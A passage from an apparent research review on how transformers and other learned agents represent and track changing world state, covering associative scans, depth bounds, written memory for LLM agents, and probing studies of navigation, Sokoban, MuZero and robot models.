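Many of the trained models appeared to use an *associative scan*, which combines neighbouring changes before applying them to anything. If ab means "do a, then b", four changes can be grouped as

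a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄).

Suppose four boxes each hold one object. Somebody swaps the contents of Boxes 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, and finally 1 and 3. The scan first works out the effect of each pair of swaps:

| An object that starts in | Swaps 1 and 2 move it to | Swaps 3 and 4 move it to | All four swaps move it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | Box 3 | Box 3 | Box 4 |
| Box 2 | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
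| Box 3 | Box 2 | Box 4 | Box 2 |
| Box 4 | Box 4 | Box 1 | Box 1 |

The last column comes from looking up each result of the first pair in the column for the second pair. For example, the first pair moves an object from Box 1 to Box 3, and the second pair moves whatever is in Box 3 to Box 4, so the object ends up in Box 4. One layer can work out both pairs at the same time, and the next can combine them. Each further layer doubles the number of changes covered, so 100 changes need seven layers.

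The middle columns show how objects move regardless of what the boxes contain, so they don't give the contents of any box at any moment. A probe for the current contents could therefore fail in an early layer even if the model was already partway through computing the answer.

To test for the scan, Li, Guo and Andreas took two sequences that differed only in their first permutation. They ran the model on one sequence, replacing the activations at the first k positions of a layer with those from a run on the other. In a scan, information about the first permutation reaches roughly twice as far along the sequence with each layer. As expected for a scan, changing the answer from a deeper layer required replacing a much longer stretch of activations. Probes for the complete order also worked on exponentially longer sequences at deeper layers. The researchers found no evidence that the models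 applied the permutations one at a time or combined them all in a fixed number of layers.

In a variant, some models first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which halves the possible orders (from 24 to 12 in the example), and then used a scan to choose among the rest. These models generally did worse on sequences longer than those they were trained on. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned.

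### Why the tasks lead to different methods

Tang and colleagues suspect that their models don't need to combine changes because the box texts name the objects. Each instruction also names the box, so the last sentence about the watch gives its location, whatever happened earlier. A model can check all the sentences in parallel. By contrast, "swap Boxes 1 and 3" moves whatever the earlier swaps put there, so its effect on a particular object depends on everything that came before.

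The training also differs. Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models on the task itself and asked for the complete order after every change, which encourages the model to work out the whole state at each step. Othello-GPT's training does the same. Tang and colleagues tested models without special training and asked about one box at the end. Either difference could explain the results. It would be useful to test ordinary language models on texts with long chains of swaps that name no objects. Li, Guo and Andreas say they don't know whether models use the same mechanisms for situations described in natural language.

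Tang and colleagues' test across layers doesn't rule out a scan either, because they looked for earlier contents at the last position, where a scan would never produce them. My only reason for thinking a scan is unlikely in the box task is that the task doesn't need one.

### How many layers the work takes

Even if the history determines the state, a model may have too few layers to work it out. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. *Automata* are systems with a finite number of states, where the current state and the next input determine the next state. They call a method a *shortcut* if it needs far fewer layers than there are inputs.

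The simplest example is a light switch that somebody presses many times. One attention layer can add up all the presses and the MLP can check whether the total is odd, so a transformer can tell whether the light is on without following each press. A robot in a corridor is harder, because a step towards the wall has no effect when the robot is already there. The shortcut here is to find the last time the robot was at a wall and add up its moves from that point. Liu and colleagues found attention heads that detected the walls this way in networks they had trained.

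They prove that every automaton has a shortcut whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Many automata have one with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. These automata can be built from counters, like the light switch, and memories that an input can overwrite. The box texts seem to need little more than such memories, since each sentence about the watch overwrites its previous place. A fixed number of layers can't track arbitrary rearrangements of five objects, unless two classes of computation that most theorists believe to be different turn out to be the same.

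Two other papers work out how the number of layers must grow. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) assumes that each attention layer can initially follow only one link in a chain of dependent changes. Under this assumption, it shows that a transformer needs at least log₂(c + 1) attention layers, rounded up, for a chain of c changes. A chain of seven changes would need at least three layers.

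*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to track any automaton through n inputs. By this formula, 32 layers suffice for 64 inputs and 80 layers for about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it ignores the rounding.) A better construction might need fewer layers, so the same depths may be enough for longer inputs.

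Merrill and Sabharwal also trained networks of different sizes to track rearrangements of five objects, and measured the longest sequence on which each stayed at least 95% accurate. The number of layers d and this length n roughly followed

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8.

Doubling the length therefore took about five more layers. By this fit, a 6-layer network can follow about 23 rearrangements and a 24-layer network can follow about 310. Widening a network helped much less. Doubling the width of a 6-layer network added only about seven rearrangements. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) suggests from these experiments that networks may need depth that grows logarithmically with length to learn such tasks in practice.

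Shortcuts can also be fragile. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 inputs, and the best network for each automaton was more than 99% accurate on similar sequences. But on the light-switch task, accuracy fell when the proportion of presses changed or the sequences got longer. A recurrent network made no mistakes on the same tests. It only has to store whether the light is on, whereas the shortcut first counts all the presses, and some totals may never have come up in training.

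### State that moves up the layers

Mozer and colleagues think this is a basic weakness of transformers. Information in a transformer moves forwards through the text and upwards through the layers, but never down to a lower layer. If each state depends on the previous state and the new input, sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), a model that updates the state step by step must compute sₜ in a higher layer than sₜ₋₁. The state moves up with each update until there are no layers left.

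They accept that a model can avoid this by combining many updates into one, as the associative scan does. But they object that Merrill and Sabharwal's proof shows only that suitable networks exist, not that training will find them. The training experiments partly address this objection, but they cover one artificial task and used 100 million examples. Ordinary text doesn't give a model that many examples of any single kind of state tracking.

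Even with enough layers, a result that appears only near the top has limited use, because the lower layers can't read it when they process the following words. Mozer and colleagues give the example of Fred, who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Lepori and colleagues found that Gemma2-9B settled on the riverbank meaning only in its upper layers. If the model is later asked whether Fred will find a cash machine at this bank, the lower layers start from an ambiguous "bank" and may connect the cash machine with a financial bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model from Google, first advised Fred on footwear for a riverbank and then told him he would very likely find a cash machine there. Mozer and colleagues say newer models make this error much less often, but think it reveals a limitation of the architecture.

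### Writing the state down

A model can get around the shortage of layers by writing out its reasoning. After the first of the four swaps, it might write the new contents of all the boxes. Those words become part of its context, so even the lowest layer can use them when the model processes the second swap. Each step then involves only one change, however many came before, and the model keeps the running state in its text instead of its activations.

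Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out intermediate states and to pay more attention to recent words. Like the recurrent network, these transformers stayed accurate on the light-switch task with longer sequences and different proportions of presses. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) found that MLP neurons in late layers play a key part in tracking the state in models that write out such steps. The researchers could identify each state from its own set of neurons with nearly 100% accuracy.

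Adding layers is a more efficient remedy than writing out steps. Merrill and Sabharwal show that on the hardest of these problems, a number of layers proportional to log n is enough, but the number of written steps must grow faster than log n. Mozer and colleagues also think a model shouldn't have to write anything down to make an inference that people make without noticing, such as which meaning of "bank" is intended.

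A model also may not use a fact it has written down. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 in its thinking mode to choose a secret number and answer guesses with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". It chose 42 in its written reasoning, but when the user guessed 42, it answered "lower", even though the chosen number was still in its context.

### What a failed probe at the last token can mean

Because of these mechanisms, a probe at the last position may miss a fact that the model encodes or is about to work out. In the stories about drinks, the last position held a pointer to the right drink for many layers before it held the drink itself. In the swap texts, information about the sock stayed at its first mention until the model needed it. In a scan, a position can hold the combined effect of several changes before it holds any state. Probes recovered walls poorly at the last tokens of the GPT-OSS-20B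 agent's prompt, and the model may likewise encode them at the cells where they appear.

A powerful enough probe that reads every position at once could work out the contents of every box itself, so researchers have to look in particular places for signs that the model has already combined the facts.

Tang and colleagues probed the activations at the box numbers in the instructions, where a running state would most naturally appear. In Llama-3.1-70B, their probes found 51% of the objects that were in the box at that moment, but only 15% of their positive predictions were correct. For CodeLlama-13B the figures were 29% and 13%. The activations there don't hold a usable list of the contents in a form that a linear probe can read. Together with the layer test and the tag for removed objects, this makes a running state in these models unlikely. The failed global probes alone would have been much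 weaker evidence.

Patching can test for a running state more directly. Researchers could run the model on a second text in which the boxes have different contents, then copy its activations between the last instruction and the question into the same positions in the original run. If the model keeps a running state there, its answer about any box should match the second text. If it works out a box's contents only when asked, it should still retrieve the object from the original description.

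### The context as an outside memory

O'Regan and Noë described the visible world as an outside memory that people consult instead of copying it into their heads. The context seems to serve a language model in a similar way, though this comparison is mine. Both let an agent hold a pointer to a fact instead of the fact itself. In the block-copying task, people used their gaze to pick out "this block", and Llama-3-70B held something like "the first drink" before it retrieved the word "beer".

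If somebody moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1, anyone who opens Box 1 will find it there, even if they know nothing about the move. A transcript, however, only gains new sentences. "The apple is in Box 0" stays in the context after the move, and the model has to work out that a later sentence overrides it. The errors with removed objects arise at this step.

The transcript shows where the watch was two sentences ago, but it omits any change that nobody reports, such as another program deleting a file after an agent has listed the folder.

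When a model uses earlier text, its attention heads read the activations at those positions rather than the bare words. These activations already contain the addresses and tags the model computed when it first processed the words. It computed them before it reached the question, and it can't change them afterwards.

People and transformers also differ in which steps are difficult. A person can look at only one place at a time, and turning to see a distant model takes effort, but the colour of a block is obvious at a glance. A transformer's attention heads can read every earlier position at once, but combining what they read is difficult when each change depends on the one before. A transformer therefore gains little by storing a separate copy of a fact that a single sentence states, but gains much more by storing the result of a long chain of changes, either in its activations or in writing.

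## What agents must carry when the history is hidden, cut or summarised

A language model can work out a fact on demand only if its context still determines that fact, and often it does not. The agent may have made a decision without writing it down, the software that runs the agent may have cut or condensed the transcript, or the world may have changed while the agent was doing something else. Researchers study these situations by controlling the text an agent receives. Their experiments show which written records are enough for a task, but not what the network encodes when it reads them, because they do not probe its activations.

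### A secret word that nobody wrote down

In Hangman, a host thinks of a word and a player guesses its letters. The word is part of the world state because it determines the reply to every later guess, but the conversation does not contain it. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as the host. These models reason in writing before they reply, and can pick a word in that reasoning. The researchers deleted the reasoning after every turn, as standard chat software does. At the next guess, the model could see that it had agreed to play, but not which word it had chosen.

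A player might never notice the problem, because a host without a word can still give replies that fit at least one word. Baldelli and colleagues therefore copied each conversation into several branches after four turns. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, either the revealed word or one of four others that fitted the replies so far. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word, rejected the other four and had not given the word away earlier. A model that answered "yes" at random one time in five would pass about 8% of games.

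The table shows how often each model passed, out of 50 games per entry:

| What the model keeps between turns | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| The conversation and facts extracted by Mem0 | 2% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| The conversation and all its past reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| A private note it may rewrite when it chooses | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |
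| A private note it must rewrite every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts from a conversation and retrieves them later, can't help here because the word never appears in the conversation. Three similar systems did no better, with pass rates between 0% and 14%. The private notes worked because the model could write the word in them. They usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the accumulated reasoning required.

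Memory was not always enough. In a second task, models played a patient with a hidden illness. Requiring a note raised GPT-OSS-120B's pass rate from 26% to 96%, but Qwen3-32B's only from 12% to 18%, largely because Qwen3-32B tended to name the illness during the conversation.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no agent can both keep a secret and stay consistent if it sees only the conversation. Suppose "cat" and "dog" both fit the replies so far and the player guesses the letter C. The right reply depends on the secret word, but the conversation is the same in both cases, so the agent must be equally likely to say yes whichever word is secret.

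This argument assumes that the secret could be either word. An agent that always chose "cat" would meet the paper's definitions of secrecy and consistency without any memory, because it could work out the word again each turn. A transformer could even vary its word from game to game, if the exact wording of its first reply determined the word and it worked the word out again whenever it read that reply. The low scores suggest that these models rarely do this. An agent therefore needs to write down only the choices it can't work out again from what it will still see.

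### Records of many changes

Agent software often shortens transcripts because they become expensive to process or too long for the model. Shortening can also help the model, which may use a long record badly. *RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a list of preferences in 15 categories, followed by a series of changes, such as a switch from liking dogs to disliking them, and asked for the updated list. Over 125 random runs, errors grew roughly in proportion to the number of changes, even though every change was still in the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, so its rate of decline may be a poor guide to current ones.

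Gautam and colleagues' coding agent did lose part of its history, because it could see the results of only its last five steps. Its tasks required changes in several files and took about 58 steps on average. When the researchers added a running list of all the agent's edits, with the file and line numbers of each, it solved 43.9% more tasks, averaged over three styles of instruction. Without the list, it had solved only between 12% and 27% of the tasks. The agent's own earlier comments remained in its context, so the list may have helped partly by collecting facts that the model could still have found there.

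### Transcripts and summaries

Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *State Design Matters*, compared full transcripts with summaries. After each step, the model wrote a new summary, which the instructions limited to 25 tokens. In Tower of Hanoi, the agent had to move three disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Messenger, it had to fetch a message and take it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. A score of 1 means that the agent completed the task:

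| Model | Hanoi, transcript | Hanoi, summary | Messenger, transcript | Messenger, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Seven of the eight models tested did better at the Tower of Hanoi with a summary. The best next move depends only on where the disks are now, and the prompt always shows this. The transcript therefore contains nothing else the agent needs, and mainly hinders it.

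A summary for Messenger has to preserve more, and the models often left out important details. In one case, Llama3.1-8B noted that a scientist, a ship and a robot were nearby, but not how far away they were. In a third set of tasks, weaker models sometimes recorded that they had picked up an object when they had not, and then stopped, wrongly treating the task as finished. A false summary can be worse than a missing one, since the acting model has no transcript to check it against.

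Wong and colleagues had a program write an exact description of the disks and the goal, so they could tell whether a model failed because its summary was bad or because it used the summary badly. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.35 with the transcript, 0.49 with its own summary and 0.57 with the exact description. LLaVA-Phi3, a much smaller model, scored 0.20, 0.16 and 0.00, so it couldn't use the compressed state even when that state was correct.

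The format of the state also matters. Llama3.3-70B scored 0.67 at Hanoi when the prompt described the pegs in plain words, 0.27 when it gave the same facts as a dictionary, and 0.22 when it gave them as a matrix. Some models mistook the −1 that marks an empty place in the matrix for a disk. So an agent may fail with a compact record even when the record contains every fact it needs.

These scores come from only five or ten runs each and vary between experiments. With the full transcript, DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.46 at Hanoi in one experiment and 0.35 in another. The system also still had to keep the full transcript, because the summarising step read all of it. The comparison shows what the acting model can do without, but adding summaries increased the total text the system processed.

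### Programs that decide what to keep

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, did discard the transcript. They searched for programs that update a small written record s at each step t:

sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁).

The program φ receives the previous record, the latest observation oₜ and the agent's last action aₜ₋₁, and can also read the goal. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, wrote and revised the programs. The agent that used the records ran on the same model. The search favoured short records, but required the agent to succeed at least 90% as often as it did with the full transcript. This requirement is weaker than π∗-irrelevance because it allows the agent to choose different actions.

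The researchers ran a separate search for each of ten kinds of task, six in simulated households and four in simulated science labs. They tested the programs three times on 254 new tasks. The agent succeeded in 81.9% of runs with the compact records and 80.2% with full transcripts, a difference that chance could explain. When it had to find an object and put it somewhere else, its average input fell from 281 tokens with full transcripts to 82 with the compact records.

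The choice of facts mattered as well as the length of the record. Chittepu and colleagues also gave the agent only its most recent steps, cut to about the length of the compact record. Its overall success rate fell to 71.9%, and its success rate at finding and placing an object was 70%, compared with 96% with the compact record. A short window of recent steps can omit which places the agent has already searched.

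The program for this task records where the agent is, what it is holding, which places it has searched and which it still has to search. Once the agent sees the object, the program deletes the list of places left to search. What it keeps therefore depends on the stage of the task as well as the task itself. For two other kinds of task, the search for programs found nothing better than a list of the last 40 steps. Those tasks may need more information, or the search may have missed a better program.

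To find out which facts the agent relied on, the researchers hid one group of fields at a time while the program kept updating the full record. Hiding progress through the task lowered the success rate by 36.1 percentage points. Hiding the search history lowered it by 29.1 points, hiding facts about objects and containers by 15.5, and hiding the agent's current location by 5.2. Hiding the goal had no measurable effect, because it was already in the instructions.

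In the cleaning tasks, hiding the marks that showed which objects were clean reduced success from 73% to 4%. The agent found the right object but kept cleaning it until it ran out of steps. It never mentioned the marks in its reasoning or actions, so counting mentions would not have shown their importance.

Hiding a field intervenes on the written record, not directly on the network's activations. It shows that the agent needed the field when it had only the rest of that record, but a different record might let it infer the same fact. The network may also encode much more than the record contains, such as what people usually do with clean plates, or it may ignore parts of the record.

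The programs seem to reflect the tasks more than the behaviour of one model. When the researchers gave the unchanged household programs to Qwen-3.5-397B, its success was 1.5 points lower than with full transcripts, a difference that could again be due to chance.

The compact record saves more tokens as the task gets longer. In a grid of nine rooms with a limit of 576 steps, the transcript grew by 48.5 tokens per step and reached about 27,500 tokens, while the input with the compact record stayed at about 250. The program calculated the agent's position from its turns and forward moves, much as Brooks's robots did, and recorded where the agent had last seen the target.

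### Checking whether the record is still true

Neither a transcript nor a summary of it includes changes that nobody reported, so the agent sometimes has to look again.

Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, studied when an agent should check its beliefs against the world. Their agent, which runs on GPT-4o mini, keeps a written list of beliefs, such as whether a door is locked or a tool is available. Checking a belief replaces it with the true value but uses one step. Their method, EnvProbe, scores each belief by adding up its importance to the task, its relevance to the next action, the time since the agent last checked it and the agent's stated uncertainty about it. The agent checks the highest-scoring belief if its score passes a threshold and the agent has checks left.

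Song and Cai prove an upper limit on success that shows the cost of checking. Suppose an agent has H steps, makes P checks and needs K useful actions. If each action is useful with probability at most η, then

P(success) ≤ η(H − P) / K.

If an agent has 30 steps, needs 20 useful actions and has η = 0.8, its chance of success is at most 80% with ten checks and at most 60% with fifteen. More checks can raise the chance of success only if they increase η by preventing enough useless actions.

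In a world of tools that depend on one another, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end with EnvProbe, compared with 31.3% when it checked at regular intervals. The gain was smaller in two worlds with changing locations, locks and routes, where 34.1% were correct with EnvProbe and 30.3% with regular checks. One might expect well-chosen checks to help more in those worlds, because an agent can partly infer changes that its own actions cause, but not changes that happen independently. Song and Cai suggest that they helped less because the agent was poor at judging which of its beliefs had become unreliable.

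Checking only the beliefs an agent says it is uncertain about also misses the false beliefs it holds confidently. If it has ten false beliefs and is confident about six, this method can find at most four.

The evidence that checking beats not checking is weak. Song and Cai say that EnvProbe substantially improves accuracy over agents that never check, but most of their reported comparisons are with regular checking. In the worlds with changing locations, agents that never checked ended with 38.7% of their beliefs correct, compared with 34.1% for EnvProbe. The two figures may come from different sets of runs, so they do not show that checking did harm. In the tool world, where EnvProbe gained most, it recorded no check that corrected a false belief. Song and Cai attribute this to limitations in the scoring, but we can't yet tell whether corrected beliefs produced the gain.

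When Song and Cai removed uncertainty from the score in the tool world, the share of correct beliefs rose from 43.1% to 48.8%, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. These beliefs are also written text, so the result bears on how complete and accurate a record should be, not on how much the network encodes.

### The cost of storing, recomputing and looking again

An agent that needs a fact can store it, work it out again from a saved transcript, or look at the world. Sometimes only one of these is possible. A secret word exists only if the agent stores it, and the agent can find a change that nobody reported only by looking. When all three are possible, the best choice depends on the resources each one uses.

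Suppose an agent walks among seven boxes for 100 steps and needs to know at the end whether Box 1 contains the watch. We can measure each cost by the number of tokens the model has to read, using two figures from Chittepu and colleagues' grid of rooms. The transcript grows by 48.5 tokens per step, and each extra step with a compact record means reading about 250 tokens. The other numbers are invented:

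- **Storing** adds a ten-token note to the record, which the model reads at all 100 steps. This costs 1,000 tokens.
- **Recomputing** means reading the saved transcript once, at the end. This costs 100 × 48.5 = 4,850 tokens.
- **Looking again** takes one step if the box is within reach, which costs 250 tokens. If the box is ten steps away, the agent needs 21 steps to go there, look and return, which costs 5,250 tokens.

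The costs change if the agent doesn't know which box it will need, or if it probably won't need the fact at all:

| Method | Needs Box 1 | Needs one box, unknown until the end | Needs Box 1 with probability 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 1,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| Recompute | 4,850 | 4,850 | about 243 |
| Look, box within reach | 250 | 250 | about 13 |
| Look, box ten steps away | 5,250 | 5,250 | about 263 |

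If the boxes are far away, the agent should store the contents of Box 1 when it knows it will need them. It should not store the contents of all seven boxes in case it needs one, because reading the transcript once takes less work. If it needed two boxes at different times, it might have to read the transcript twice, and storing all seven would then be better. If a box is within reach, looking inside always takes the least work, much as people looked back at a nearby pattern instead of memorising it.

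These token counts assume that every method gives the right answer. A model makes more mistakes as the number of changes in a transcript grows, which favours storing a note, but the note can go out of date, so looking is sometimes better. Suppose the agent has a note about Box 1, and there is a probability q that somebody has moved the watch. Acting on a false note would waste 30 steps, or 7,500 tokens, so checking first is worthwhile if it uses fewer than 7,500q tokens. That requires q to be above about 3% for a box within reach, and above 70% for a box ten steps away.

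## Probing navigation, puzzle and robot agents

The agents in those experiments kept their records in text, which researchers can read and edit directly. Agents that walk through a simulated house, push boxes around a board or move a robot arm usually keep what they remember in their activations. Many carry only a fixed-size vector or an earlier camera frame from one step to the next, so they can't reread their history. These agents learn from rewards or by imitating demonstrations, so they gain only from representing what improves their actions, whereas a model that predicts text can gain from representing anything the text might mention later.

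### Finding the way without sight

In an early landmark study, *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents by reward to walk to a given point in simulated copies of real houses. At each step, an agent received only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading. The simulator calculated the position and heading by adding up the agent's movements, whereas Brooks's robots had to keep track of these themselves. The agent could walk 25 centimetres forwards, turn 10 degrees or stop. Its memory was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

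In houses they had never entered, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time, about as often as an agent with a depth camera (94.0%). Their routes were longer, and on a scale where 100 means always taking the shortest path, they scored 62.9 while the agent with the camera scored 83.0. A rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall in its way scored only 46, even when the researchers supplied the direction to turn at each wall.

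The agents almost never succeeded when their memory covered only the latest step, and they improved as it covered more steps, up to about 1,000, or 89 metres of walking. They had no sense of touch, but an agent can infer that it has hit something when a step forwards moves it less than usual. A linear probe on the memory detected these collisions with 98% accuracy, and with 96% accuracy when it used only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers.

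Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, showing where it was possible to walk within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The drawn and true plans overlapped by 32.5% on average (their intersection divided by their union). When they led an untrained agent along the same paths, the overlap was only 12.5%. The drawing network filled in some of the plan using what it had learned about houses. For example, if the agent had followed one wall, the network often added a parallel wall to make a corridor. But it could do this with either agent's memory, so the gap between the two scores is evidence that the trained agent had stored something about the layout.

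### A transplanted memory

To test whether this information is useful for navigation, Wijmans and colleagues copied an agent's final memory into a second agent, which they had trained to start with such a memory. The second agent then made the same journey from the beginning and scored 85.0 for efficiency, compared with 62.9 for the first agent. Second agents that began with a blank memory, or one from an untrained network, scored about 13 points lower than that, so the stored information accounts for about 13 of the 22 points gained.

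The transplanted memory was just as useful on the return journey, and the second agent took shortcuts through places the first had never visited. A stored list of turns would not explain either result.

The memory also seems to leave things out. Wijmans and colleagues trained networks to work out from this memory where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. The networks made larger errors for detours, which the researchers define as parts of a path that roughly form a loop. They conclude that the agent forgets detours because they don't help it reach the goal, which would partly explain the shortcuts. But loops are also harder to guess than steady progress, so the larger errors don't by themselves show that the agent forgot the detours.

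Other results varied with the agents' training and sensors. An agent trained in a single house, with coordinates that never changed, memorized the shortest routes and always succeeded there, but it failed in every other house. It had presumably stored the layout in its weights, where a probe of its memory might not find it. The researchers also tried to decode floor plans from the memories of agents with depth cameras, but found no convincing evidence of any. They suspect that sight allows easier solutions that don't require a map. This result fits the idea of the world as an outside memory, but the sighted agents may have encoded the layout in a form the probe couldn't detect.

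### Plans on a Sokoban board

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards, without an explicit model of how the board changes. The network receives the whole board as input at every step. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and the network updates these numbers three times before every move.

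The researchers probed each square for two facts about the future: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". They got the correct answers by letting the agent finish the game. Linear probes that read only the 32 numbers for a square did far better than probes of the raw board, so the network had computed much of this information itself.

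The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network built several routes at once, extending them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a route that proved impossible. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately. During training, extra time began to help the network reliably only once the probes could decode its plans.

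To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. As in the Othello experiments, they added the probe's directions to the activations, using "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. With this edit in the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases when it had to walk the route, and in 80.6% when it had to push a box along it. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

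Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found much of the plan without probes in a network of the same design. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square, and a *channel* is one of these numbers taken across all squares. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 represented future paths, while eight mainly represented the positions of targets, boxes or the agent. The weights between path channels extend a route one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which stop a route or travel back along it and erase its last steps. These weights therefore contain part of a model of how the board changes. When the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the network solved a 40×40 level despite training only on 10×10 boards.

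Taufeeque and colleagues also erased what some channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the path channels cut the share of puzzles the network solved by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference is not mainly due to the number of channels erased. The network's memory evidently matters most for unfinished plans. The network can read the boxes and walls from the board again at the next step, as the agent in the text grid could, but it needs many updates to build a plan.

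These experiments were not designed to measure how much of the board the network represents. All four boxes matter to the task, because each has to reach a target. A more informative test would compare probes for walls that block a route with probes for walls that no sensible route comes near.

### What MuZero's model keeps

MuZero learns an explicit model of how its environment changes, but the model is trained to predict only rewards, values and MuZero's own choices of action, not the next observation. *Proper Value Equivalence* proves, under a mild smoothness assumption, that reducing a variant of MuZero's training error also brings the model closer to value equivalence for the policy that collects its data, meaning that the model gives the correct values for that policy. The proof does not guarantee that the model will be right about other policies.

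He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested this in three environments: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the video game Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, they measured the error

| Σ γᵏ(rₖ − uₖ) |,

where rₖ is the true reward at step k, uₖ is the reward the model predicts, γ discounts later rewards, and the sum runs from k = 0 to h − 1. When MuZero followed its own policy, the error was close to zero over short sequences but grew over longer ones. It was also larger for actions that MuZero was unlikely to choose. With the pole and the spacecraft, models from early in training misjudged the better policies that the same agent learned later.

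This limits what MuZero can discover by planning. Its search normally favours actions to which its policy already gives high probability. When He and colleagues removed this bias and replaced the learned value estimates with simulated play inside the model, planning failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. They conclude that the policy also keeps the search where the model is accurate.

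MuZero's model may be worse for unusual actions because its training lets it leave out details that don't affect its usual choices, or because it was trained on few examples of such actions. Training the same model on more varied actions would help separate these explanations. The experiments also measure only predicted rewards, and MuZero's internal state could encode the position of the ball or spacecraft accurately even when the model predicts the wrong reward.

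### Robot controllers built on language models

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, receives camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the milk", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start from a model already trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot demonstrations.

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) probed OpenVLA while it moved a bowl to a plate in ten simulated tasks. They defined 224 statements about objects, such as "the bowl is on the plate", and 12 about actions, such as "the robot has grasped the bowl". After they dropped statements whose truth hardly ever changed, linear probes predicted whether the rest were true with more than 90% accuracy in most of the 33 layers tested.

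These scores may overstate how complete the representation is because, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, the test was easy. Everything except two black bowls started in the same place in every task. The instruction also specified where to find the right bowl, for example between the plate and a small dish, so a probe could predict much of the layout from the words alone. The researchers kept any statement that was true in at least 1% of frames, so rare events inflate the scores further, as absent objects did in the box task.

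Other probes can't test whether an agent represents the whole state because they target only what the task needs. *ProbeAct* (2026), for instance, trains a non-linear probe to find the positions of relevant objects so that a robot can recover from failures. Success at this wouldn't show whether the model also encodes objects the robot can ignore.

### Named and unnamed objects

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes the comparison that these studies lack, using MolmoBot, which has two parts. The first processes the instruction and images from two cameras, and the second combines its output with the robot's joint readings to produce movements. The researchers moved the target object around a simulated table and trained linear probes on the first part. Three directions in its activations were enough to predict the target's position with an R² of 0.75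 in houses excluded from the probes' training. The position information was at the instruction's words and the last token, between layers 12 and 21, with little at the image tokens.

They then looked for a map of the whole table in three ways:

- They decoded a map of the space the target occupied from the last token. It was no more accurate than a map decoded from the target's three true coordinates, so they found no sign of a broader map there.
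- They tested whether each small patch of the image encodes the presence of an object that the instruction doesn't name. It does, and much better than the patch's position or colour alone would predict.
- They trained one probe on the table positions of all visible objects and another on the target alone. As the target moved, the first probe failed to follow it, while the second succeeded with the fixed camera.

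MolmoBot therefore seems to work out a position in the room for the object it has to pick up, but to leave information about other objects in the image patches where they appear. This resembles REPLACE, where the last token position held what the next action needed and the words for each object held that object's location. The MolmoBot result is good evidence for a task-specific representation at the last token, but it doesn't exclude a complete representation across the whole network, since a more powerful decoder might reconstruct the table from all the patches.

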